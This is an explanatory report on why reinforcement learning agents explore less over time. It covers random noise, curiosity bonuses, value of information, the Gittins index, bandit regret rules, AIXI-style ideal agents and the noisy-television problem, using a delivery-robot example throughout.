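# Whether an AI's curiosity can give way to pure efficiency, and what causes the change

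## What exploration, curiosity and efficiency mean in a learning system

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Unlike systems that learn from examples someone else has collected, a reinforcement learner gathers its own data, and what it gathers depends on what it does. At every step it can use what it already knows or try to find out more, and it often cannot do both. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) describes it as one of the field's crucial open problems.

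Many learning systems explore a lot at first and much less later. This change can be called curiosity giving way to efficiency, a description that fits several quite different events. We need a few terms to tell them apart.

### Agent, policy and reward

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a clinic across town. The robot is the agent, the thing that acts, and the town is its environment. At each junction, the robot's sensors supply an observation, which it uses to work out its current state (its location, the time of day and its battery charge). It then takes an action by choosing a street. When it reaches the clinic, it receives a reward, which is a single number. Here the reward is minus the number of minutes the trip took, so quicker trips score higher.

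The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of learning is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and not only on the next step. For a task with no fixed end, Amin and colleagues write the total as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now; with $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for about 90%. The future therefore matters more to some systems than to others, and new knowledge only pays off in the future.

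During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Engineers often then fix the weights and put the robot to work. The policy still chooses streets, but the results no longer change it.

Now suppose the robot, still in training, has driven the High Street many times and expects the trip to take 20 minutes. It has driven the canal road once, in heavy rain, and that trip took 26 minutes. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, which is the High Street. Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to gain information, as the robot would by driving the canal road again.

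The robot can correct a rating that is too high more easily than one that is too low. The philosopher Nagel (2023) points out in *Natural curiosity* that a learner keeps returning to an option it rates too highly, so disappointing results soon lower the rating. A robot that only exploits never goes back to an option it rates too low, so that rating stays too low. If the canal road takes 15 minutes in dry weather, one wet morning on it will add five minutes to each of this robot's dry-weather deliveries for as long as it works.

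### Four places where exploration can sit

The robot's turn into an unfamiliar street could have at least four causes, and someone watching cannot tell which from the turn alone.

The training algorithm may have added random variation to the robot's choices. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the algorithm picks a random action some small percentage of the time and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. The randomness comes from a few lines of code outside the network, not from anything the network has learned. Amin and colleagues call such methods undirected because they don't use information about what the agent has yet to find out. They warn that random choice can slow learning and lead a physical robot to repeat unsafe actions.

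Or the engineers may have given the robot an intrinsic reward in addition to the reward for the task. An intrinsic reward is given for novelty, surprise or learning itself. The robot then takes a seldom-used street because doing so earns extra reward.

A third possibility is learned exploration, in which the trained policy itself uses its memory to seek information. If the robot trains in hundreds of towns, each with a different quickest route, a policy that tries three or four streets on the first morning and then settles on the best will collect more reward than one that settles at once. Ordinary training on delivery times therefore strengthens the habit of exploring first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) describes meta-reinforcement learning, in which systems train this way across many related tasks. These systems can keep learning through the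 network's activity even when their weights are frozen, and their exploration can look more like testing hypotheses than random trial. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) also starts from the finding that a policy with memory can learn to explore from reward maximisation alone.

Finally, the robot may calculate whether to explore. Using probabilities for how long each street takes, it estimates how much time it would save by knowing more, and explores if it expects to save more time than it would spend finding out. Amin and colleagues group this calculation with learned exploration as "deliberate exploration", but the two are better kept apart here because they can go wrong in different ways. Learned exploration is a habit shaped by the towns in which the robot trained, whereas the calculation depends on the accuracy of the robot's current beliefs about this town.

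Random variation from the training algorithm can disappear suddenly while everything the system has learned stays the same. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced the widely used algorithm TD3, provides a clear example. During training, the researchers added a little random noise to each action. Every 5,000 steps, in runs of a million, they paused to measure performance over ten episodes with the noise off. This source of exploration was therefore removed and restored about 200 times in each run, and switching it off or on did not change the network.

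Game-playing programs make the same switch once, at the end. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing 44 million games against itself. As *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes, the training procedure added noise to the program's initial move probabilities and then drew each move at random, in proportion to how much attention the search had given it. In evaluation AlphaZero simply played the move with the most attention. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives a fuller account for Leela, a chess engine on the same plan. At each point in its search, Leela follows the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average value found so far below the move, and a bonus equal to

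$$c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{all}}}}{1+n}.$$

Here $p$ is the network's initial probability for the move, $n$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $n_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant that sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is large for moves that look promising and have had few visits. The formula is the same in training and in deployment. At deployment, Leela drops the added noise and the random draw, and plays the most visited move. Its search still visits neglected moves, so Leela keeps exploring while it considers its options, but it no longer experiments with the moves it plays.

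If an engineer sets the delivery robot's exploration rate, ε, to zero on a Friday evening, the robot will take the High Street every time on Monday. A clerk at the depot might well report that it has lost its curiosity. But its weights and its estimates of every street are the same as on Friday, so the new behavior can be explained without any change in its goals.

The other sources of exploration work differently. An intrinsic reward works by changing the weights, so a robot with fixed weights may keep favouring the streets the bonus taught it to favour, even after the bonus stops. Learned exploration also continues after the weights are fixed, because it runs on memory. The method in *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) is a borderline case, because it adds noise to the network's weights but lets training adjust the size of that noise. The resulting agents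 scored substantially higher than agents with conventional exploration on a wide range of Atari video games. If the noise in such a network shrinks, training has shrunk it, so the system has learned to explore less.

### Curiosity as behaviour, as a drive and as a feeling

"Curiosity" has a looser meaning than "exploration". *Development and Testing of the Curiosity in Classrooms Framework and Coding Protocol* notes that researchers have used the term for recognising that one does not know something, for the excitement or unease that may accompany this, and for the desire to find out. When the term is applied to machines, it helps to separate behaviour, drive and feeling.

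Curiosity as behaviour is information-seeking that an observer can record, regardless of what causes it. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studies this kind of curiosity in language models. It classifies the questions that models ask people, separates curiosity-oriented questions from other conversational habits, and limits its claims to curiosity "as it is expressed through conversation".

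Curiosity as a drive is something in the system that makes it seek information apart from its use for the task. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea, in *Merits of curiosity*, similarly treat curiosity as a desire for rewards that the agent generates internally, such as a reward for novelty. Experiments on animals suggest how to detect such a drive. Nagel recounts a study in which researchers dropped shellfish and plastic toys into octopus tanks. Hungry octopuses handled the food more than well-fed ones did, but they handled the toys equally often whether hungry or not. That counts against the idea that they were merely checking whether the toys were edible. In a similar test, researchers could put the robot in a town where it already has solid evidence that the High Street is quickest, make sure that no other route could help, and see whether it still turns into side streets. If it does, and the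 random variation is off, something other than delivery times is causing it to do so.

Philosophers disagree about how sharply a drive differs from ordinary inquiry. Peter Carruthers, whose account Nagel discusses, thinks the difference is mostly one of time scale. On his view, we weigh what we are curious about against long-standing interests, and practical inquiries against current goals. Nagel doubts that this captures how strange curiosity can be. She cites an experiment in which people waited in a room with some trick pens. On average, they clicked 4.16 pens that might give them an electric shock, compared with 1.69 that they knew were harmless and 1.03 that they knew would shock them. It is unlikely that they all had a long-standing interest in pens. Nagel proposes that surprise itself acts as a reward, which would let even an animal with no concept of knowledge have a drive to gain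 it. The dispute matters less for machines, because engineers can check whether they included such a reward. It still matters to some extent, because training on the task alone might produce a policy that favours novelty even though nobody specified this.

A system can explore without being driven by curiosity. AlphaZero tried huge numbers of unusual moves and learned a great deal about chess, but its training rewarded only the results of games. Nagel (2023) uses it in *Knowledge and surprise* as her example of a completely incurious agent that gains knowledge.

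Curiosity can also mean a feeling. In *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) review theories that treat human curiosity as an unpleasant sense of deprivation, an emotion, or the anticipation of a reward. In their own model, a gap in someone's knowledge arouses curiosity if the person judges it relevant, new and manageable, while a gap that seems relevant but unmanageable produces anxiety and avoidance. They distinguish the conscious feeling from the search for knowledge that it motivates. Whether a machine has such feelings would not change whether or why its exploration declines, so behaviour and drive are enough to explain that decline.

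### Efficient behaviour, narrowing and three robots

Efficient behaviour here means gathering information only when the benefit to the system's goal justifies the effort, so it can include exploration. A delivery robot that has just arrived in a town where it will work for five years may be efficient in taking a different route every morning for a fortnight, while one due to be scrapped on Friday is probably more efficient if it sticks to the High Street.

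Narrowing is the loss of exploration that would still have been useful. Counting how often a system varies its behaviour is not enough to detect it, because the count doesn't measure what further exploration would have gained. For example, if three robots each take the High Street every day for a month, their identical logs can't show whether any of them has narrowed.

One robot has driven every plausible street, in all kinds of traffic, often enough that another trial would be very unlikely to improve its choice. We call this the finished robot. It is efficient for it to keep taking the High Street, which is the quickest route.

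The hasty robot has narrowed. It gave up on the canal road after that one wet morning, even though that road is quicker in its town and it would learn this in a few more trips.

In the stuck robot's town the canal road is also quicker, but exploring more would not help the robot, because its network has lost its plasticity, the capacity to go on learning from new data. The robot could drive the canal road in 15 minutes for a week and its policy would not change. Its present repetition is not strictly narrowing, since information that a robot cannot use has no value to it. The repetition even meets the definition of efficient behaviour, so efficient behaviour does not prove that a system is healthy.

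*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) starts from the standard view that an agent has converged when its behaviour or performance in each state of the environment stops changing. All three robots meet this definition, so it does not distinguish between them. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats every agent as if it were searching through a set of possible behaviours, and defines a continual learner as one whose search never ends. This definition identifies robots that keep searching, but it cannot be used to judge whether a robot that stopped was right to stop.

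Telling the three robots apart requires someone to intervene. A person can time the other streets with a stopwatch, and will find no quicker route in the finished robot's town. The other two robots can then be steered down the canal road for twenty dry mornings with learning switched on. The hasty robot's estimate should fall from 26 minutes towards 15, and it should change its route. The stuck robot should go back to the High Street as soon as it is free to.

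The finished robot also counts as efficient only while the town stays the same. An environment is stationary if its rules and rewards do not change over time, and towns are not stationary. If the council opens a bridge that cuts the trip to ten minutes, a robot that never checks other routes will miss it. Its behaviour will have gone from efficient to narrowing, even though its route has not changed. Amin and colleagues cite 1990 work by Richard Sutton on mazes that changed over time, which found that taking apparently inferior actions was essential for efficient learning, even though it could reduce reward in the short run.

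A claim that an AI's curiosity has given way to efficiency could mean that an engineer switched off its random variation, its intrinsic reward faded, a learned habit of exploring gradually disappeared, it correctly calculated that further search would not be worthwhile, its environment changed, or its network can no longer learn. The rest of this report examines which of these changes happen and what causes each.

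## When a rational explorer stops exploring

The robot that had finished learning stopped exploring because no further trip could have improved its route. A robot that calculates whether each experiment is worthwhile can have good reason to stop much sooner, while parts of the town are still unknown to it. It may have too little time left to use what it learns, or the answer may be too little use to justify the experiment. Neither reason requires a drive to fade or a goal to change.

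### The value of one more trip

Suppose the robot starts work in a new town, where the depot scores each delivery from 0 to 1. Deliveries by the main road always score 0.6. The robot has never driven through the town's tunnel. It believes there is a 30% chance that deliveries through the tunnel always score 0.9 and a 70% chance that they always score 0.2. One trip through the tunnel will show which is true.

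That first trip scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 on average, which is 0.19 less than the main road. From then on the robot can take whichever road is better, so its average rises to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. Over $N$ deliveries, trying the tunnel first has an expected total score of $0.41 + 0.69(N-1)$, compared with $0.6N$ for staying on the main road. With three deliveries left, trying the tunnel scores slightly less (1.79 compared with 1.80), but with four it scores more (2.48 compared with 2.40). The robot should therefore try the tunnel only if at least four deliveries remain.

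The difference between the two totals is the value of information. If $a$ is the known payoff and $v$ the unknown one,

$$\text{value of information} = (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(v-a,\,0)] - (a-\mathbb{E}[v]),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the benefit. It ignores cases where $v$ is below $a$, because a robot that finds the tunnel slow simply goes back to the main road. Here it comes to 0.09 for each later delivery. The second term is the 0.19 that the robot expects to give up on the test trip.

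The number of remaining deliveries, the robot's horizon, affects only the benefit. A discovery can improve only the deliveries that come after it, so a robot that is going to experiment should do it early. Trying the tunnel has an expected value of 8.72 with 100 deliveries left, but -0.01 with three left and the same beliefs.

Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the horizon of whoever makes the choice. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) models a line of agents who each control a few rounds, see all the data gathered so far, and choose what is optimal for their own rounds. In the tunnel town, a line of robots that each made three deliveries would never try the tunnel, even if the line went on for years.

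### When the world changes

Suppose the robot has tried the tunnel and scored 0.2. If the town is stationary, it should never go back. But suppose that after each delivery there is a 2% chance that the council reworks the tunnel's traffic lights, which draws its score afresh with the same odds as before. After $k$ deliveries, the chance that the tunnel is now good is

$$0.3\,(1-0.98^k),$$

which starts at zero and climbs towards 0.3.

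This example assumes that 20 deliveries will follow a second test and that nothing changes after it. If the tunnel has become good, the robot gains 0.3 on the test trip and on each of the next 20, for a total of 6.3. If the tunnel is still bad, the robot loses 0.4 once. The test is worthwhile once the chance of a good tunnel passes about 6%, which happens after 11 deliveries. If only five deliveries will follow the test, the chance must pass 18%, which happens after 47 deliveries. If only two will follow, the chance never gets high enough, however long the robot waits.

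The robot explores, settles into a routine for 11 deliveries and then explores again, even though its goal and its way of choosing stay the same throughout. A network trained in many changing towns may learn to behave similarly without doing any of these calculations.

There is also less to learn as evidence builds up, even for an agent that wants only information. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how such an agent should plan. In one of their examples, the agent flips a coin of unknown bias. If it starts with every bias equally likely, the information it can expect from $T$ flips grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so going from 100 flips to 1,000 teaches it roughly as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The decline depends on what the agent is exploring. They also describe an endless supply of ever richer gambling machines, from which the expected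 information grows without limit.

### The Gittins index

When several roads are untried, the value of trying one depends on what the robot might try next, and the possibilities multiply. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and each option is called an "arm". Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle as saying that the problem sapped so much of Allied analysts' energy during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

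In 1979, John Gittins published a solution for an important class of these problems. He gave each option a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends on that option alone, and showed that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index as how good a guaranteed alternative would have to be before the uncertain option stopped being worth a try.

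The tunnel's index is easy to work out. Let the robot discount the future by a factor $\gamma$ instead of counting a fixed number of deliveries, and call the guaranteed payoff $g$. Taking $g$ for ever is worth $g/(1-\gamma)$. Driving the tunnel once, and then taking whichever is better for ever, is worth $0.41 + \gamma(0.27+0.7g)/(1-\gamma)$. The two are equal when

$$g = \frac{0.41-0.14\gamma}{1-0.7\gamma}.$$

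With $\gamma = 0.9$ the index is 0.77, which is above the main road's 0.6, so the robot tries the tunnel. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the index is only 0.52, so the robot never tries it.

Scully and Terenin's main example puts an explicit cost on exploring. An agent has already opened a box containing 10. A second box holds 14 or nothing with equal probability, and a third holds 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. Opening either costs 1, and the agent may keep only one prize. If it could open just one more box, the second would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the indices are 12 for the second box and 13 for the third, and opening the third first is slightly better overall (11.4 against 11.3), because the agent can still open the second afterwards. The agent stops as soon as the best prize it has found exceeds the index of every closed box. If opening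 a box cost 3, the indices would fall to 8 and 3, and the agent would keep its 10 without opening either box.

Part of an option's index is a premium for what the agent might learn from choosing it. Gittins and Wang (1992) showed in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* that, in several standard cases, if two options have the same expected immediate reward, the more uncertain one has the larger premium. As the agent gathers evidence about an option, the premium shrinks and the index approaches the option's expected immediate reward.

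The theorem holds only under fairly strict conditions. The options must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about another. Each option must also stay unchanged while the agent leaves it alone, a condition that the tunnel with the changing traffic lights breaks. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, also list an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor. With a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, choosing by index is no longer exactly optimal, although *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) found it almost indistinguishable from the optimum in tests with two options and short horizons.

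### Settling for ever on the worse option

An optimal learner can settle permanently on the worse option. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) imagined a shop that chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount of his work in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a seller who follows the optimal policy is not, in general, certain to eventually learn the truth about demand. Economists call this incomplete learning.

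The tunnel example shows how this happens when results are noisy. Suppose the depot now scores a delivery 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, and the chance of being on time is 0.6 by the main road, 0.9 through a good tunnel and 0.2 through a bad one. A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 should still try the tunnel first. If that trip is late, Bayes' rule cuts the probability that the tunnel is good from 30% to about 5%. A second tunnel trip would lower the robot's expected score for that delivery by 0.36. Even if the trip revealed for certain whether the tunnel is good, that knowledge would raise the expected discounted total of later scores by only 0.14. So the robot returns to the main road. Trips there give it no information about the tunnel, so its estimate stays at 5% permanently.

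The first trip through a good tunnel is late one time in ten. So in at least a tenth of the towns where the tunnel is the better road, this robot takes the worse road forever without having made a mistake. The hasty robot, which gave up on the canal road after one wet morning, may have calculated just as well. It has still narrowed, because more trips would have been worthwhile, but nobody could have known that from the evidence it had.

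Discounting is essential to this result, as both Harrison and colleagues and Jacko note. With a factor of 0.9, everything after today is worth only nine deliveries, however long the robot goes on working, which limits how much any discovery can be worth. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) found the same pattern in a much more general setting, with the agent's beliefs always settling, though not always on the truth.

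Learning can also stop because the chosen action happens to be uninformative. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is right. The chance of a sale at price $p$ is $1.4-0.9p$ on the first curve and $0.8-0.3p$ on the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. Suppose the seller always charges the price that maximises expected profit on the next customer, and currently gives the second curve a probability of two thirds. That price is exactly 1. The seller learns nothing from whether the customer buys, so it keeps charging 1 and never finds out which curve is right. Its expected revenue is about 8% below the best possible if the first curve is right, and 6% below if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that modest changes to this short-sighted policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however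 many customers come. They also report a 1984 result by Andrew McLennan that a seller who plans ahead but discounts the future can get stuck at such a price too.

### Rules that never quite stop

Statisticians who dislike this outcome judge learners by regret, which is how much less a learner earns than it would have by choosing the best option from the start. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces the measure to Herbert Robbins in 1952. The unlucky robot loses 0.3 per delivery on average, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of deliveries. Jacko describes the school that Robbins founded as putting finding the better arm ahead of everything earned along the way, whereas Gittins's school trades the two off at a rate set by the discount factor.

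One way to keep regret low is to give neglected options a growing advantage. Upper confidence bound rules add an allowance for uncertainty to each option's average payoff and choose the highest total. In a well-known version called UCB1 the allowance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the option. While the robot avoids the tunnel, $n$ stays the same and $t$ rises. The allowance creeps upwards until the tunnel gets another chance.

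Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses chance instead. Before each choice, the agent draws one possible state of the world at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and acts as if that state were true. A robot that thinks the tunnel has a 5% chance of being good will take it on about one morning in 20. If the tunnel is good, the robot will eventually learn this from the results.

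Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the regret of any rule that does well whatever the payoffs are must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. UCB1 achieves that rate. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm, so trials of the worse option become extremely rare without ever ending. Over any short period, an agent using UCB1 would be hard to tell from one that had stopped exploring.

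Heavy discounting, rather than calculation itself, makes it right for an agent to stop exploring for good. The 2015 analysis of the finite-horizon index considers an agent with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting. With two options, the optimal Bayesian strategy never chooses one whose upper confidence bound is below the largest Gittins index, so the same limits on regret hold for it as for these rules.

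All these guarantees assume that payoffs stay fixed. Whittle, in *Restless Bandits* (1988), studied options that change even while nobody is using them. His index for an option is the extra reward for leaving it alone that would make leaving it and choosing it equally attractive. For the tunnel with the changing traffic lights, the index rises during neglect because the chance of an improvement grows. Whittle's rule is not optimal in general, and for some problems no such index exists. Later work adapted upper confidence bounds by giving old results less weight or discarding them. Garivier and Moulines, in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008), showed that if payoffs can change abruptly, no rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than about the square root of the number of rounds, which increases about 32-fold between a thousand rounds and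 a million. Agents in a changing world have to keep exploring much more than agents whose payoffs are fixed.

### Ideal agents in any possible world

In a bandit problem, a bad trial wastes one round, and the agent can then choose again. Mistakes in the real world can be harder to recover from, and some theorists have asked what exploration is rational when the environment could be almost anything. Their standard model is AIXI, an agent defined by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives each one a starting probability (together, these probabilities are its prior). It updates the probabilities based on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

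Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such an agent may never explore if it has the wrong prior. For any computable policy, such as always taking the main road, there is a prior that puts most of its weight on a punishing world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. While the agent conforms, the punishing world and the ordinary one produce identical observations, so the agent never gets evidence against the punishing world. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, the prior can be set so that the agent gives the punishing world a probability of about 91%. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent will conform as long as it expects conforming to be worth more than 0.1.

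The theorem assumes that rewards have an upper and a lower limit, that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and that someone is free to choose a perverse prior, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. The result therefore shows that optimal calculation alone does not guarantee exploration, not that a sensible prior would have the same effect. They also note that the optimal Bayesian policy does approach the best possible performance if the agent can get from any state to any other and its horizon keeps lengthening. An agent that looks only one step ahead is immune to the threat because it ignores later rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the broader finding that, for any prior that gives every environment some probability, maximising expected reward does not produce enough exploration to guarantee eventual optimality. *Embedded Universal Predictive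 Intelligence* (2025) repeats the diagnosis and notes that adding Thompson sampling can help.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a less contrived example. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this change never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, so it should explore early. If it tries at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the change will never happen rises to 102/103. Trying again would then lower its expected score from 0.5 to less than 0.46, so it stays with the safe action for good. The chance of a change falls over time here, whereas it was the same every day for the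 tunnel robot, which therefore always returned if it had enough time left.

An agent that stops exploring for good may miss higher rewards, and theorists have built agents that avoid this. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. The weak version requires this only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues list three agents that meet one standard or the other, all of which explore less and less often but never stop.

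Cohen and colleagues then prove that this kind of persistence is dangerous. Suppose an agent gives up on something after many attempts. In some computable world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable world therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies to every course of action and every number of attempts. If an action carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 4 in 100,000, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it has lost any recurring opportunity to destroy itself.

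The proof assumes that the real world offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, although Cohen and colleagues say the result holds for all existing agents of this type even without that assumption. The proof also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, which is far more than anyone would require of a delivery robot. Given their theorem, they consider it reasonable for AIXI to give up on risky exploration.

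Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, never experiments by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who might be human, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, provided its horizon stays limited and its starting assumptions do not rule out the mentor's actual behaviour. The mentor need not be an expert, but the arrangement is only as safe as the mentor. As Mentee runs out of things to learn this way, the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

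## Curiosity built in as a reward, and how it fades

Calculating the value of every experiment is far beyond a neural network that is learning a video game from the pictures on the screen. Engineers usually do something simpler and pay the network for exploring. At each step it receives

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}},$$

where $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $r_t^{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward, often called a bonus, and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. If the bonus shrinks while training continues, the exploring habits it taught can wear away again.

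### What the bonus pays for

The simplest bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. If the agent has been in a state $n$ times, the bonus might be $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$. This works on a street map, where the same junctions keep coming up. In a video game, the exact picture on the screen may never recur, so nearly every count would be one.

Prediction-error bonuses pay the agent for being wrong. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained a network to predict what follows from each action. If $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a numerical summary of the next observation and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the network's prediction of it, the bonus is

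$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling constant. The bonus tends to be large in unfamiliar places because the network has had no practice there.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced predicting the future with an arbitrary prediction task. One network, the target, has random weights that never change. Another, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation the agent meets, and the agent's bonus is the predictor's error. The predictor does better on observations like those it has trained on, so its error measures unfamiliarity. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. Its error on new pictures of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training pictures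 rose.

How wrong an agent is differs from how much it learns. Information gain measures the learning. Sun and colleagues define it as

$$g = \int p(\theta\mid h')\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid h')}{p(\theta\mid h)}\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $h$ for the agent's history before an observation and $h'$ for its history afterwards. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the next flip is as unpredictable as ever, but its information gain is close to zero.

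Learning progress is a related measure that gives a bonus equal to the fall in prediction error. If a robot's errors on a new street run 10, 6, 4 and 3, its bonuses are 4, 2 and 1.

### Why the bonus uses itself up

Suppose the High Street earns the delivery robot 0.1 more task reward than the canal road. The robot has driven the High Street so often that its curiosity bonus there is negligible. After $n$ trips along the canal road, the bonus there is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, with $\beta = 1$. After 25 trips the bonus is 0.2, so the canal road still has the higher total reward. After 100 trips it is 0.1, which equals the High Street's advantage, and after more trips the High Street has the higher total. In general, the crossover comes after $(\beta/\Delta)^2$ trips, where $\Delta$ is the task advantage, so doubling $\beta$ quadruples the number of trips. If the bonus were $1/n$ instead, the crossover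 would come after 10 trips.

The number of trips depends on $\beta$ and on the gap between the two roads, regardless of how uncertain the robot still is or how many deliveries remain, so the bonus does not measure the value of information. If trip times on the canal road hardly vary, three trips might have been enough to show which road is faster. The bonus also never recovers, because a visit count never goes down. This robot will therefore stay on the High Street even if the canal road later improves, whereas UCB1 slowly raises the allowance for a neglected road.

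Prediction-error bonuses fade because training the predictor reduces the error that the policy is rewarded for. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) write in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time". How fast the bonus fades is partly an engineering choice. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of a game in parallel in their random-network work, they trained the predictor on only a share of the data so that larger batches wouldn't change the rate of fading.

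The bonus can also disappear too early. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of two serious drawbacks of the random-network method and attributes it to the predictor's generalisation. A predictor that has learned the target well enough could also match its output on unfamiliar observations, so new places would earn little bonus. The digit experiment suggested that ordinary training does not generalise this far, though handwritten digits are much simpler than most environments. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) instead draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus converges. That analysis assumes the distributions for different states are independent, which may not be true when a neural network produces them.

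A designer can also turn curiosity down on a timetable. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, describe the schedule

$$\beta_t = \beta_0\, e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Their bonus rewards similarity to an expert's recorded states rather than novelty, but the same schedule can be applied to any bonus. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, $\beta$ halves about every 69,000 steps, whatever the agent has or hasn't seen. From outside, this looks the same as a bonus that fades because the agent has learned its surroundings. To tell them apart, researchers could leave learning switched on and put the agent somewhere unfamiliar. A prediction-error bonus should rise sharply, and the agent should explore more. If the schedule has already brought $\beta$ close to zero, the new place will make almost no difference.

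Agents sometimes keep earning a curiosity bonus after they have run out of task rewards they can collect. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the random-network agents often collected all the points they could reliably get and then repeatedly put themselves in danger, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus for them high.

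### The noisy television

A bonus that never fades can be useless. Suppose each delivery takes the robot ten steps and earns a reward of 1, or 0.1 per step. The robot's route passes a shop window where a television shows white noise. It can never predict the next picture, so watching earns it a bonus of 0.2 per step, after scaling by $\beta$. The robot would earn twice as much by watching the television forever as by making deliveries, even though it would learn nothing from watching.

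Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Their remedy is to train the network that produces the summary $\phi$ to infer which action the agent took from the observations before and after a step. The leaves don't help with this, so training doesn't push the network to include them in $\phi$, and their movement produces no bonus.

This remedy fails if the agent controls the noise. In a 3D maze, Burda and colleagues gave an agent a television that it could operate. Because its actions changed the screen, the agent could reward itself without making progress through the maze.

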